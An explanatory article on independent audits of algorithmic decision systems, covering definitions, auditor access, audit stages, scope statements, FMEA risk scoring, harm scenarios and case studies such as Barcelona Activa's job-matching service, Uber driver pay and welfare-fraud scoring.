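# Algorithm Audits of High-Stakes Systems: Scope, Reproducibility and Repair

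## What an algorithm audit is and who carries it out

In an algorithm audit, people who did not build a system check it against stated expectations, so that someone is held accountable for what they find. Audits can cover the algorithms that employers use to shortlist applicants, welfare agencies use to flag claims, and online platforms use to decide what people see. A reporter who runs thousands of queries through a search engine may be carrying out an audit. A bank employee who tests the bank's lending model before launch may also be carrying one out, as long as she had no part in building the model.

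*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. The survey used this definition to select 341 academic audit studies.

Auditors are independent here if they are outside the team that built the system, even if they work for the same company. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. An engineer's test of her own model does not meet this condition, however thorough it is.

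The target of an audit has to be something specific, ideally a system in use. A stand-in is also acceptable. For example, one audit of Proctorio, a product for supervising online exams, examined OpenCV, the open-source vision software that Proctorio uses. Birhane and colleagues excluded studies of hypothetical models that researchers had trained themselves.

Expectations can be as loose as a company's list of AI principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. Auditors may ask whether a system is fair, safe or legal, or whether it works at all.

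Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, divides accountability into three powers held by a "forum", such as a regulator, a manager or an electorate. The forum can request information, discuss it with whoever is responsible, and impose a sanction. Without the power to sanction, Kun argues, there is no accountability. Birhane and colleagues require only that an audit aim at accountability, even implicitly, so an audit that everyone ignores still counts as an audit.

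Other writers define "audit" more narrowly, and their definitions conflict. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, counts only empirical studies of publicly used systems, which excludes most checks before launch. The computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, in an interview for Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), describes AI audits as a way to learn how a system works without direct access to its internals. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want nearly the opposite for the companies that build the most capable models. They define "frontier AI auditing" as verification and evaluation based on deep access to non-public information. The broad definition covers all these uses, so anyone buying or reading an audit needs to know which kind it is.

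### Benchmarks, impact assessments and monitoring

A benchmark test scores models on a fixed set of tasks. For example, researchers might rank ten face-analysis methods by their average accuracy on a public photo collection. They aren't examining a product, and nobody has to answer for the scores. The Gender Shades study was an audit of commercial face-analysis systems, and it found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Audits and benchmarks can use the same photographs, but they differ in whose systems the researchers test and what the researchers want to happen next.

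An impact assessment is a forecast of a system's effects. One of the two worked examples in Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. Before anyone builds it, assessors can predict that a false alarm might separate a family that could have recovered. Auditors examine the tool itself and count the false alarms. Raji and colleagues sensibly treat the impact assessment as one of the documents that auditors need.

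Monitoring is routine and continuous. A company might run a script every night that alerts its engineers when a hiring tool suddenly rejects more applicants than usual. The script helps the engineers run the tool, but no independent person reaches a verdict. Brundage and colleagues would combine monitoring with auditing, because an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of a change to the system. They propose periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. The monitoring then helps show when an audit is out of date.

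### From paired testers to online platforms

Social scientists used the word "audit" for a kind of field experiment long before anyone applied it to algorithms. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who used it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Metaxa dates its start to the 1960s, with the civil rights movement.

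In a paired-tester study, two people matched on everything relevant except, say, race approach the same landlord about the same flat. Researchers record how the landlord treats each of them and repeat the exercise many times. In the written version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés and randomly name the applicant "Emily" or "Lakisha". If employers call Emily back more often, the name is the likely reason. Written applications give cleaner results than visits because two human testers always differ in more than one way and may unintentionally produce the result they expect. Both versions waste the time of people who never agreed to take part, and Sandvig and colleagues think only an important question can justify this.

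In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, studied the advertisements that Google's ad service placed beside searches for 2,184 racially associated names. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) recounts that the ads were far more likely to suggest an arrest record when the name sounded Black. Her results could not show why. Someone might have targeted the names deliberately, or users might have clicked more often on such ads.

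Sandvig and colleagues proposed this sort of test as a general method and called it an "algorithm audit". Their opening case is SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system, which listed rival airlines' flights but put American's own at the top. The company's president told Congress that American had built the system for this purpose. In 1984 regulators required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

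Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosing the code of today's platforms would achieve much. Discrimination isn't spelled out in a line of code, and a program's behaviour depends on its input data. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers argued in public about what it did. These difficulties explain the appeal of the older method, in which researchers vary the inputs and observe the outputs.

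The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no single landlord mattered much. An audit of search engines, however, is in practice an audit of Google, which held as much as 98% of the market in some countries. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected platform audits to resemble investigative reporting and to meet organised corporate opposition.

Their paper describes five audit designs. Researchers can read the code, ask users what they saw, send automated queries (scraping), create fake accounts ("sock puppets"), or recruit real people to carry out set tasks on the platform. They favoured recruiting people. Under US computer-misuse law at the time, a script that imitated a user looked legally risky, while a person paid to do the same thing probably was not.

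### Basic measures and kinds of access

Most audits of decisions about people depend on a few simple ratios. The figures below are invented. They describe a tool that picks applicants for interview, in a case where someone later established who was qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Invited to interview | 100 | 30 |
| **Selection rate** | 50% | 30% |
| **Impact ratio** | 1.00 | 0.60 |
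| Unqualified applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Unqualified but invited | 20 | 5 |
| **False positive rate** | 20% | 10% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. In Group B, 30 of 100 applicants do, so the rate is 0.30. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The highest rate here is 0.50, so Group B's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring, an impact ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

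The false positive rate is the share of people who should have received a "no" but received a "yes". In Group B that is 5 of 50. Here the mistake favours the applicant. In child-abuse screening, a "yes" means suspicion, and a false positive can lead to a family losing its children. Auditors therefore have to define "positive" before they compare rates.

The table also shows why one measure is rarely enough. Half of each group is qualified, but the tool invites 80 of the 100 qualified people in Group A and only 25 of the 50 in Group B. An auditor who checked only false positives would miss this difference.

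Which of these numbers auditors can calculate depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. They can submit matched résumés and compare the results, but to calculate a false positive rate they also need to know who was qualified. With white-box access, they can inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling an input). They might then find out which details of a résumé lower the score.

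Some of the most useful evidence comes from outside the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI companies to see training processes and governance records as well as the model itself, and to interview staff.

### In-house, contracted and outside auditors

In-house auditors work for the audited organisation but not for the team that built the system. They usually have more access than other auditors, including to training data and unfinished versions of a model, which companies tend to protect as trade secrets. They can make a product team write documentation it skipped, and they can step in before launch, when a system is still easy to abandon. An in-house auditor with access to Google's records might have been able to explain Sweeney's result.

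Internal auditors have a weakness, which Raji and colleagues acknowledge: they share an employer with the people they examine. They also report mainly to that employer. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that in-house results rarely reach anyone outside the organization, and that the public does not regard such audits as credible or independent. Ojewale and colleagues warn of audit-washing, in which an audit gives false assurance about a system.

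Contracted auditors are outside firms or experts who work under an agreement with the audited organisation, which determines what they can see. According to Brundage and colleagues, these agreements at frontier AI companies are mostly one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developer has substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some firms offer confidentiality as part of the service. Luminos.Law, a US law firm that audits AI systems, markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential". Other contracted work is published, including reports by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility on Google's celebrity face recognition and on Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar.

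Outside auditors have no contract with the audited organisation. They are journalists, academics, campaign groups and public bodies. They usually have black-box access at best, which they supplement with interviews, public-records requests and data that users donate. Most cannot compel the organisation to disclose information, but regulators with enforcement powers can, and litigants sometimes can. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, has forced the disclosure of secret contracts between companies and the UK government.

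Outside auditors can publish what they like, but they risk retaliation and attacks on their methods. Metaxa's group recently asked chatbots thousands of questions about US abortion law and checked the answers against each state's law. Average accuracy was about 78%, but it was 44% for North Dakota and 99% for Vermont. Researchers can run a study like that without any company's cooperation.

The labels "internal" and "external" are confusing because papers define them differently. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if any contract links it to the audited organisation. By that definition, the "independent auditors" that European platform law requires are internal. Verma and colleagues call hired third-party firms external, so the same auditor can be internal in one paper and external in another. It is safer to ask who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could stop publication.

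### The stages of an audit

Ojewale and colleagues identified seven stages of an audit by sorting 390 auditing tools and interviewing 35 people who do or support such work. Later papers shorten or rearrange these stages. Five steps cover the whole process: discovering harms, identifying standards, analysing performance, judging, and communicating.

An audit of the invented hiring tool might start when rejected applicants from Group B complain. The auditors adopt an impact ratio of 0.80 as the standard and measure 0.60. They judge that the tool has failed and that the employer should stop using it, and they report this to the employer, the regulator and the applicants.

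Judging is easy to leave out because a measurement can look like a conclusion. Birhane and colleagues do not list it as a separate stage, but *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) does, and its case shows why. The paper examines five reports in which US forensic laboratories tested software that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. The professional standard is written on the assumption that a laboratory will restrict its use of the software wherever the tests reveal failures. All five reports could pass as compliant, yet the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. The missing limits matter in court, where judges have excluded DNA results that fell outside the range a laboratory had validated.

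Ojewale and colleagues found many tools for measuring performance and managing standards, but far fewer for discovering harms or communicating results. Auditors often have to adapt existing tools or build their own for those last two tasks.

### A procedure for in-house auditors

Raji and colleagues wrote the best-known procedure for in-house audits. It takes place before launch and has five stages, each of which produces documents. They illustrate it with an imaginary consultancy and its two clients, one of which wants the child-abuse screening tool and the other a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

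In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could hurt and which principles the company says it follows. They hardly examine the system itself. The product team supplies its requirements and its statement of principles, and the auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment.

The next stage is mapping, in which the auditors find out who built which part and how the parts fit together, partly by interviewing the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing the ways something could fail and the consequences. For the photo booth, they find at this stage that it may exclude autistic people and others who do not smile in the expected way. Mapping produces a map of the people involved, a map of the development process, an overview of the engineering and a report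 on the interviews.

The auditors next collect artifacts, which are records that the developers should already have, and write a checklist of them. The checklist includes model cards, which describe a model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from and what it contains. The smile detector's datasheet shows that nearly 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under.

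The auditors begin testing only after this. They choose inputs likely to trigger the failures they have listed. For the screening tool, they would try varied family profiles and check whether the model has learned to associate risk with race or poverty. They record the results, along with a chart that rates each risk as high, medium or low according to how likely and severe it is.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the expectations from the scoping stage. They work with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. They also update the risk analysis, gather all the documentation into a design history file and write a summary report. The photo-booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off by default. The child-abuse project might stall or end at this stage.

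Because both clients are fictional, the paper shows how the procedure would run but offers no evidence that it changes what companies launch. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that they do not settle how close to equal a system's performance across groups must be to be acceptable. They also acknowledge that they assume someone has already decided the system needs an audit, and do not address how an organisation should choose which systems to audit and why.

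## Deciding what the audit is for and what it covers

An audit should start from a decision that someone has to make about the system, usually whether to keep it, change it, restrict its use or withdraw it. Auditors should write down which options are open, who will choose and by when, because different options call for different evidence. The invented hiring tool, for example, invited 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B. An employer who wants to repair it needs to know where in the tool the gap arises, while one who is considering withdrawing it needs to know whether recruiters would do any better on their own.

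Birhane and colleagues concluded that an audit's target, motivation and goals, and the harms it examines, shape its effect more than the details of how auditors carry it out. They compared audits by universities, newsrooms, regulators and other bodies. These bodies also differ in legal power and publicity, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of scope.

### From the decision to a scope statement

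Auditors first need to specify which system they are auditing, and a product's name is often too vague. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, count at least six features on YouTube that recommend something, including the homepage, search and autoplay. Separate teams may manage such features, and each feature may need its own audit. Auditors should also record the version or the date, since a company can replace the software before they finish writing the report.

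The same software can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. US rules for medical devices therefore depend on a device's "intended use". Raji and colleagues give the example of a tongue depressor, which differs from a Popsicle stick only in its intended use. By the same logic, an image classifier that finds cats needs much less scrutiny than one that finds tumours. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends auditing one use at a time, starting where the stakes are highest.

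Auditors then decide which people, harms and period to cover, and what to leave out. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite the auditors of the hiring platform Pymetrics, who thought what they left out was just as important as what they included. Those auditors examined one product and left out the company's other tools because they could not access them. *Equity at the point of care*, on AI in obstetric emergencies, covers only tools that are in use with patients and can trigger an action, such as paging a response team or releasing blood. It leaves out prediction models that no hospital has deployed.

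A scope statement for an invented city council might read:

> This audit will inform the council's decision, due on 30 June 2027, to keep, change, restrict or withdraw version 3.2 of its applicant-scoring tool for clerical jobs. It covers the process from the job advertisement to the invitation to interview, including the recruiters' review of the scores, for everyone who started an application in 2026, whether or not they finished it. The auditors will examine whether the process rejects people who meet the advertised requirements, and whether it does so more often for women, disabled people or people aged 55 and over. They will not examine privacy, which the council's data protection officer is reviewing. They will also not examine final job offers, because the council has no usable interview records. The vendor has refused access to the model's weights, so the auditors may be unable to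 explain individual scores. The findings will apply to version 3.2 only.

Each exclusion in the scope statement has a reason, and the privacy review has a named owner. If the council later advertised the tool as "independently audited" for privacy, anyone could cite the scope statement to dispute the claim.

It also matters who writes the statement. HireVue, a hiring-software company, set the scope of an audit that it had commissioned itself.

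### Ranking the harms

Auditors can rarely test for every harm, so they have to rank them. Many use failure modes and effects analysis, the safety-engineering method that Raji and colleagues begin at the mapping stage. In its traditional form, a team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence (O), severity (S) and lack of detectability (D). Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

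RPN = O × S × D

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, scored a simplified hospital process. An AI system marks possible tumours on a scan, and physicians interpret the result and decide on treatment. An occurrence score of 1 means that the failure happens less than 0.01% of the time, and 10 means more than 5%. Severity runs from no effect to catastrophe. A 10 for lack of detectability means that staff would catch the failure at most 20% of the time. These are some of their scores:

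| Failure | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is not robust and gives a wrong result | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| A physician misreads the data through human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| A physician misreads the data because of faulty AI output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
| The model receives unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| The hardware fails | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The score of 240 is high largely because Mercolli and colleagues assumed that they had no information about the model's robustness, and so gave it the worst possible score for detectability. They suggest having a second person sign off each decision, which would make errors easier to catch. If that cut the detectability score from 10 to 4, the total would fall to 96 and the physicians' mistakes would top the list. Those mistakes are in the table only because the team scored the whole clinical process rather than the software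 alone.

The arithmetic has a well-known flaw in that the scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks is mathematically invalid, as Quality Digest explains. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Risk Assessment using Fuzzy Theory* (2020) adds that the formula treats the three factors as equally important, which is not always realistic. For example, a frequent nuisance (10 × 2 × 2) and a rare catastrophe (2 × 10 × 2) both score 40. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) reports that a newer standard has introduced a rating called "action priority" for ranking failures.

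Meßmer and Degeling reject the calculation for harms to human rights. They think it is "borderline cynical" to put a number on damage to someone's self-esteem, and impossible to determine objectively how likely such damage is. They sort harms into "high" and "normal" priority, with no "low" category because they think threats to fundamental rights should never be ranked low. A harm's priority depends on how many people it affects, whether anyone can reverse or remedy it, and what safeguards already exist.

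In one example, a recommender promotes a fake medicine and a young adult with mental health problems is poisoned. Few people may be harmed this way, but the harm is irreversible, so the priority is high. Advertisements that make users insecure about their bodies get normal priority because people see similar ones in other media. On a fashion platform, the same advertisements could be high priority.

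Scoring is still useful for making a team explain its assumptions, as long as nobody treats the product as a measurement. A sensible safeguard is to test for every harm with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total score. Any ranking should also consider how easily each harm can be detected, although Meßmer and Degeling do not include this. A jobseeker whose profile never appears in a recruiter's search has no reason to complain, so the harm can continue for years.

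### Turning a worry into a testable situation

A team can't score "harm to mental well-being" because the phrase covers too many different things, but the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess risks about this broad. Meßmer and Degeling propose breaking each risk down into scenarios, each defined by the answers to five questions. The table shows their worked example for TikTok. The right-hand column applies the same questions to an invented public job service.

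| Question | TikTok | Public job service |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm? | An individual user | A jobseeker |
| What characterises them? | Early twenties, in a personal crisis | A woman aged 46 to 55 |
| What is the harm? | Excessive exposure to videos that show or describe self-harm | A lower chance of being shortlisted than men of her age |
| What part does the system play? | The recommender behind the "For You" feed selects the videos | Staff choose search filters, and the software returns matching profiles |
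| What is the wider effect? | A worse mental health crisis among young adults | Lower pay for older women |

Before writing scenarios, auditors study the platform. They ask what the company tries to maximise, who the users are, what kind of media they share and which features recommend content. TikTok tries to maximise daily users and the time they spend in the app, and its users are relatively young. Both facts make the scenario more plausible, as does a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found TikTok's feed could draw users into long runs of depressing videos.

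Auditors could test part of this scenario by setting up fake accounts that behave like a young adult in crisis and counting how many self-harm videos the feed recommends. They would still have to decide how many is "excessive", and the count would measure only exposure. To show that exposure makes users worse off, they would need other evidence, such as psychological research. An effect on a whole generation is harder still to establish. Listing these claims separately makes it harder for auditors to test one and say they have shown them all.

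One worry usually leads to several scenarios. For example, TikTok might quietly hide supportive videos by mental health activists, or show people's videos to users known for bullying. Each scenario needs a different test, so the auditors have to rank the scenarios too.

The method's main weakness is that auditors test only for harms that someone has thought of. Meßmer and Degeling therefore want users, affected groups and outside researchers to help write the scenarios. Some auditors organise such discussions with a stakeholder matrix, a grid that maps each group to its concerns.

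### The audit of Barcelona's employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, runs a service that matches jobseekers with employers. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the whole process, which has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords.
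4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns a set of profiles.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and makes the final choice.

The data cover September 2017 to September 2022 and contain about 497,000 entries. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the number of people is probably smaller.

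The overall results looked fair, and an auditor who checked only those would have passed the system. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. If men made up the rest, the impact ratio was about 0.93.

Shortlisting rates for particular kinds of job were less equal:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
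|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men in low-paid and part-time work and worse in everything else. The mid-salary ratio of 0.786 is just under the four-fifths threshold, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). But the threshold is an American benchmark with no equivalent in Spanish or EU law, so the high-salary ratio being slightly above it should carry little weight. In 15 of 20 sectors, the process also matched women with lower-paid vacancies than men, and the difference was statistically significant in 12 of those.

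The ratio was 0.77 for women aged 46 to 55 and 0.295 for non-binary candidates. Galdón-Clavell treats the non-binary figure as only indicative because the group was small, with 285 candidates.

People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but none appeared among the candidates. An impact ratio can't show this, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the candidates with official labour-force statistics. Older people may not have registered, or searches and employers' requirements may have excluded them. Someone may also have removed them while cleaning the data, in which case their absence would not be evidence of how the service treated them.

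An audit of TalentClue alone would have covered only the search and the profiles it returned. It might have established whether the platform ranks women lower, which Galdón-Clavell could not. But it would have missed the drop in women's share of candidates in real estate and architecture, from 27.0% of those matched to 14.6% of those shortlisted. Analysts draw up the shortlists by hand, although TalentClue's ranking may influence them. A platform audit would also have missed any unnecessary requirements in the employers' vacancies and the absence of older candidates from the agency's pool.

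Galdón-Clavell presents all these disparities as evidence for auditing the whole process, but some of them are evidence for breaking the numbers down further. An auditor could find the mid-salary gap from shortlisting records alone, without studying employers or analysts. The drop between matching and shortlisting is better evidence for a broad scope, because it appears only when an auditor compares the two stages.

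The vendor did not tell the agency or the audit team how TalentClue matches and ranks candidates, how much weight it gives to each signal, or what any internal fairness tests had found. The agency did not record the analysts' keywords, their use of TalentClue's sex and age filters, or their reasons for rejecting candidates. It also did not systematically collect outcomes after sending out a shortlist, which makes the near-equal hiring figures less reassuring.

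The data also did not include candidates' qualifications or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts, and does not blame any one of them.

The audit was part of an EU research project, and the conditions of the grant further narrowed its scope to bias and fairness, one of twelve risk categories used by Eticas, Galdón-Clavell's organisation. A preliminary review identified privacy and governance as possible risks, but the audit did not assess them. Barcelona Activa could use the findings to decide whether to log its searches or review its shortlists. To decide whether to keep the system, it would also need to know whether the shortlists contain suitable people.

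The choice of period mattered too, because an audit of 2017 alone would have found a much larger gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates than an audit of 2022 alone. The gap fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates also fell by half, from about 18% to 9%, which by itself would have cut the gap to a little over 3 points. The rest of the fall means that the two rates also converged in relative terms, though the data aren't enough to explain why.

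### Narrow or broad?

A narrow audit gives the audited organisation something definite to answer. Birhane and colleagues found that audits tend to have more impact when they name a specific target and make specific demands. Broad findings are easier to deflect. In Barcelona, for example, the vendor could blame the analysts, the analysts could blame the employers, and the audit's data could not show who was responsible.

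After a narrow audit, an organisation may repair only what the auditors tested. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested three commercial face-analysis services on photographs of 80 celebrities. Microsoft and Amazon had both released new versions after public criticism in earlier audits for errors in classifying gender. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-served of four groups defined by gender and skin type.

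| Service | Gender classification | Age classification |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai (no earlier public audit) | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Microsoft and Amazon had small gaps on the task that auditors had publicised and very large gaps on age. One would expect this pattern if companies fix what they are criticised for, but three companies are too few to prove that the audits caused it.

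Raji, Gebru and colleagues also question whether gender classification was worth repairing. Even an accurate classifier can reinforce stereotypes and exclude transgender and non-binary people. An audit that measures only whether accuracy is equal across groups can make such a task look acceptable.

An audit with a narrow scope can leave a system's objective unexamined. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* describes a hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' health needs because it used health-care costs as a stand-in for them. An auditor who checked only how accurately the algorithm predicted costs would not have questioned that choice.

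An audit of the model alone would also miss the human decisions around it. *From model failure to system harm* traces how patients come to harm in health care. A flaw in the data or design produces a bad output, which a clinician accepts, questions or ignores, and the patient's treatment may change as a result. Even a correct output can be dangerous if the hospital has set the alert threshold badly.

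Few audits go much further. Davis and colleagues reviewed "system integration audits", which examine how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with their surroundings or with other systems. Aviation has had similar audits since the 1960s. The reviewers' search for AI audits returned 4,259 documents, of which 58 qualified. These figures don't show what share of AI audits cover system integration, because the 4,259 documents included more than 1,400 duplicates and many irrelevant papers.

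Of the 58 papers Davis and colleagues reviewed, about half (51.7%) covered the setting in which people use the system, and 77.6% covered its wider social and organisational surroundings. But 65.5% proposed or outlined an audit approach rather than applying an existing one. Some, including a study of software that classifies skin cancers, claimed to audit a system but measured only the model. Davis and colleagues also cite an earlier count of responsible-AI measures, in which 57.3% applied to the model and 3% to the full system. The Davis search ended in November 2024, so it missed later work such as the Barcelona audit.

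Birhane and colleagues found a similar shortage. Only 15 of the 337 academic audit abstracts they analysed came from studies of the wider setting, which they call "ecosystem audits". They advise auditors to be highly specific while still considering that setting.

Auditors can ask a narrow question and follow it through the whole process. *Equity at the point of care* does this for obstetric emergencies, following each case from the alert to the staff's response, the arrival of blood or access to an operating room, and the patient's outcome. It uses the times that hospital systems record at each step. If help arrives later for one group of patients, the hospital can see at which step the delay began.

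## Involving the people the system affects

People who live or work under a system often know things about it that auditors can't see from outside. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of Uber's pay in the UK in which drivers contributed at almost every stage. The researchers worked for two years with drivers and with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

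In 2023 Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's fee vary independently. Drivers objected that this made their pay opaque and unpredictable.

Drivers also helped to set priorities. In one session, the researchers asked 15 drivers to comment on draft charts. Most valued a chart that showed hourly pay calculated in two ways. Uber counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger, while a UK employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting. An auditor who used only Uber's definition would have left out the unpaid waiting.

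The evidence came from 258 drivers, who used their legal right to a copy of their personal data to get Uber's records of 1.5 million trips. Drivers and organisers then checked whether the researchers had interpreted the data correctly. In the year after dynamic pricing began, Uber's median cut rose, most drivers earned less per hour, and they spent more time waiting for jobs. A driver couldn't have worked out Uber's cut of a trip from the app, because it doesn't show what the passenger paid.

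Affected people can also judge repairs. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) gave users filters and an "auto-fairness" function to correct biased results in a test search engine. One user said that filtering felt like "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

### Being consulted and having a say

An organisation that consults people can still ignore their views. People have a say only if they can change something, such as the audit's scope, or publish results the organisation would rather keep private.

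ORCAA, a US auditing firm, interviewed people inside and outside HireVue when it audited the company's hiring software. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) reports that HireVue then put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. The people ORCAA interviewed may have influenced the findings, but they had no control over who read them. By contrast, *FairFare* (2025) describes an audit of ride-hailing pay that researchers designed with labour organisers. The organisers set the audit's goal, which was a law on pay transparency.

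Official records can blur this difference. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) analysed 22 documents about three public systems in the US. One system, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county said it had made community engagement a priority and counted six meetings about the project. But the "external stakeholders" in its process evaluation were people such as caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge. None of the documents showed families taking part, although the tool used their data.

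In Oakland, California, the city council must consider the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission before it approves new surveillance technology, which gives residents more influence than a meeting alone would. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the City Attorney's office of failing to hand over documents the commission had requested.

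Auditors can avoid confusion by listing participants' powers in the scope statement. For example, participants might be able to add to the harms the audit tests for or publish a dissent alongside the report.

### The ethical matrix

The ethical matrix is a table of stakeholders against concerns. ORCAA, which the mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded, adapted it from a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. O'Neil (2023), in *Dealing with High Impact AI*, says that her firm's audits start with the question "For whom could this fail?" Auditors then work through these steps:

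1. Choose one use of the system and establish who uses it, on whom and for what decision.
2. List everyone it could affect, including its builders and users. Each group gets a row. A subgroup with its own worries, such as darker-skinned people in an audit of face recognition, gets a separate row.
3. Ask representatives of each group how the system could fail or succeed for them, without technical language. Their answers become the columns.
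4. Fill in and colour each cell. Red means grave harm or a breach of a fixed limit such as a law, yellow means some ethical worry, and green means no worry. The colour depends on how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly.
5. Compare the rows to see who gains and who loses from each kind of error.
6. Write a statistical test and a remedy for each of the gravest risks. This last step comes from the California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides.

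An article in MIT Sloan Management Review applies the matrix to Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took down in 2023 after it gave users harmful diet advice. Visitors with eating disorders get their own row because bad advice could trigger a relapse. The article says that this kind of audit could have prevented the failure. This is plausible, but the people who wrote it work with the method commercially and drew the matrix after they knew what had gone wrong.

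Auditors usually choose whom to interview and which cells of the matrix to colour red, so the matrix doesn't by itself give anyone a say. Auditors should show participants the finished table and record any disagreement.

### A matrix for a welfare-fraud score

Amsterdam piloted a tool called Smart Check on applications for social assistance. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city trained it on historical data, and it used 15 data points to pick out applications for further investigation. An employee then checked those applications. The matrix below is for an invented city with a similar tool, and its entries are examples of what auditors might hear in interviews.

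| | The tool flags an honest application | The tool misses a false application | Nobody can explain a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest applicants** | Red: money for rent and food arrives late | Green: no direct harm | Red: they can't correct a wrong record |
| **Honest applicants born abroad** | Red: the same delay, perhaps more often | Green: no direct harm | Red: they may also struggle with official letters |
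| **Investigators** | Yellow: they waste time | Yellow: they miss cases | Yellow: they don't know what to check |
| **The city** | Yellow: it has to handle complaints | Yellow: it loses money | Yellow: it may lose appeals |

The auditors next turn the red cells into tests and remedies:

| Concern | Test | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | Compare waiting times for honest applicants with and without a flag | Pay applicants while the investigation continues |
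| More false flags for people born abroad | Compare false positive rates | Retrain, restrict or withdraw the tool |
| Wrong records | Count how many disputed records the city corrects, and how quickly | Give reasons and name an official who can change the decision |

For the second test, suppose investigators check a random sample of applications, whether or not the tool flagged them. They find 1,000 honest applications from people born abroad and 4,000 from other people. The tool had flagged 120 of the first group and 240 of the second. A false positive is an honest application that the tool flagged, so the false positive rates are 12% and 6%, and honest applicants born abroad are twice as likely to face an investigation. If the city investigated only flagged applications, it couldn't calculate these rates, because it wouldn't know how many unflagged applications were honest.

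Authorities don't always test their models for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

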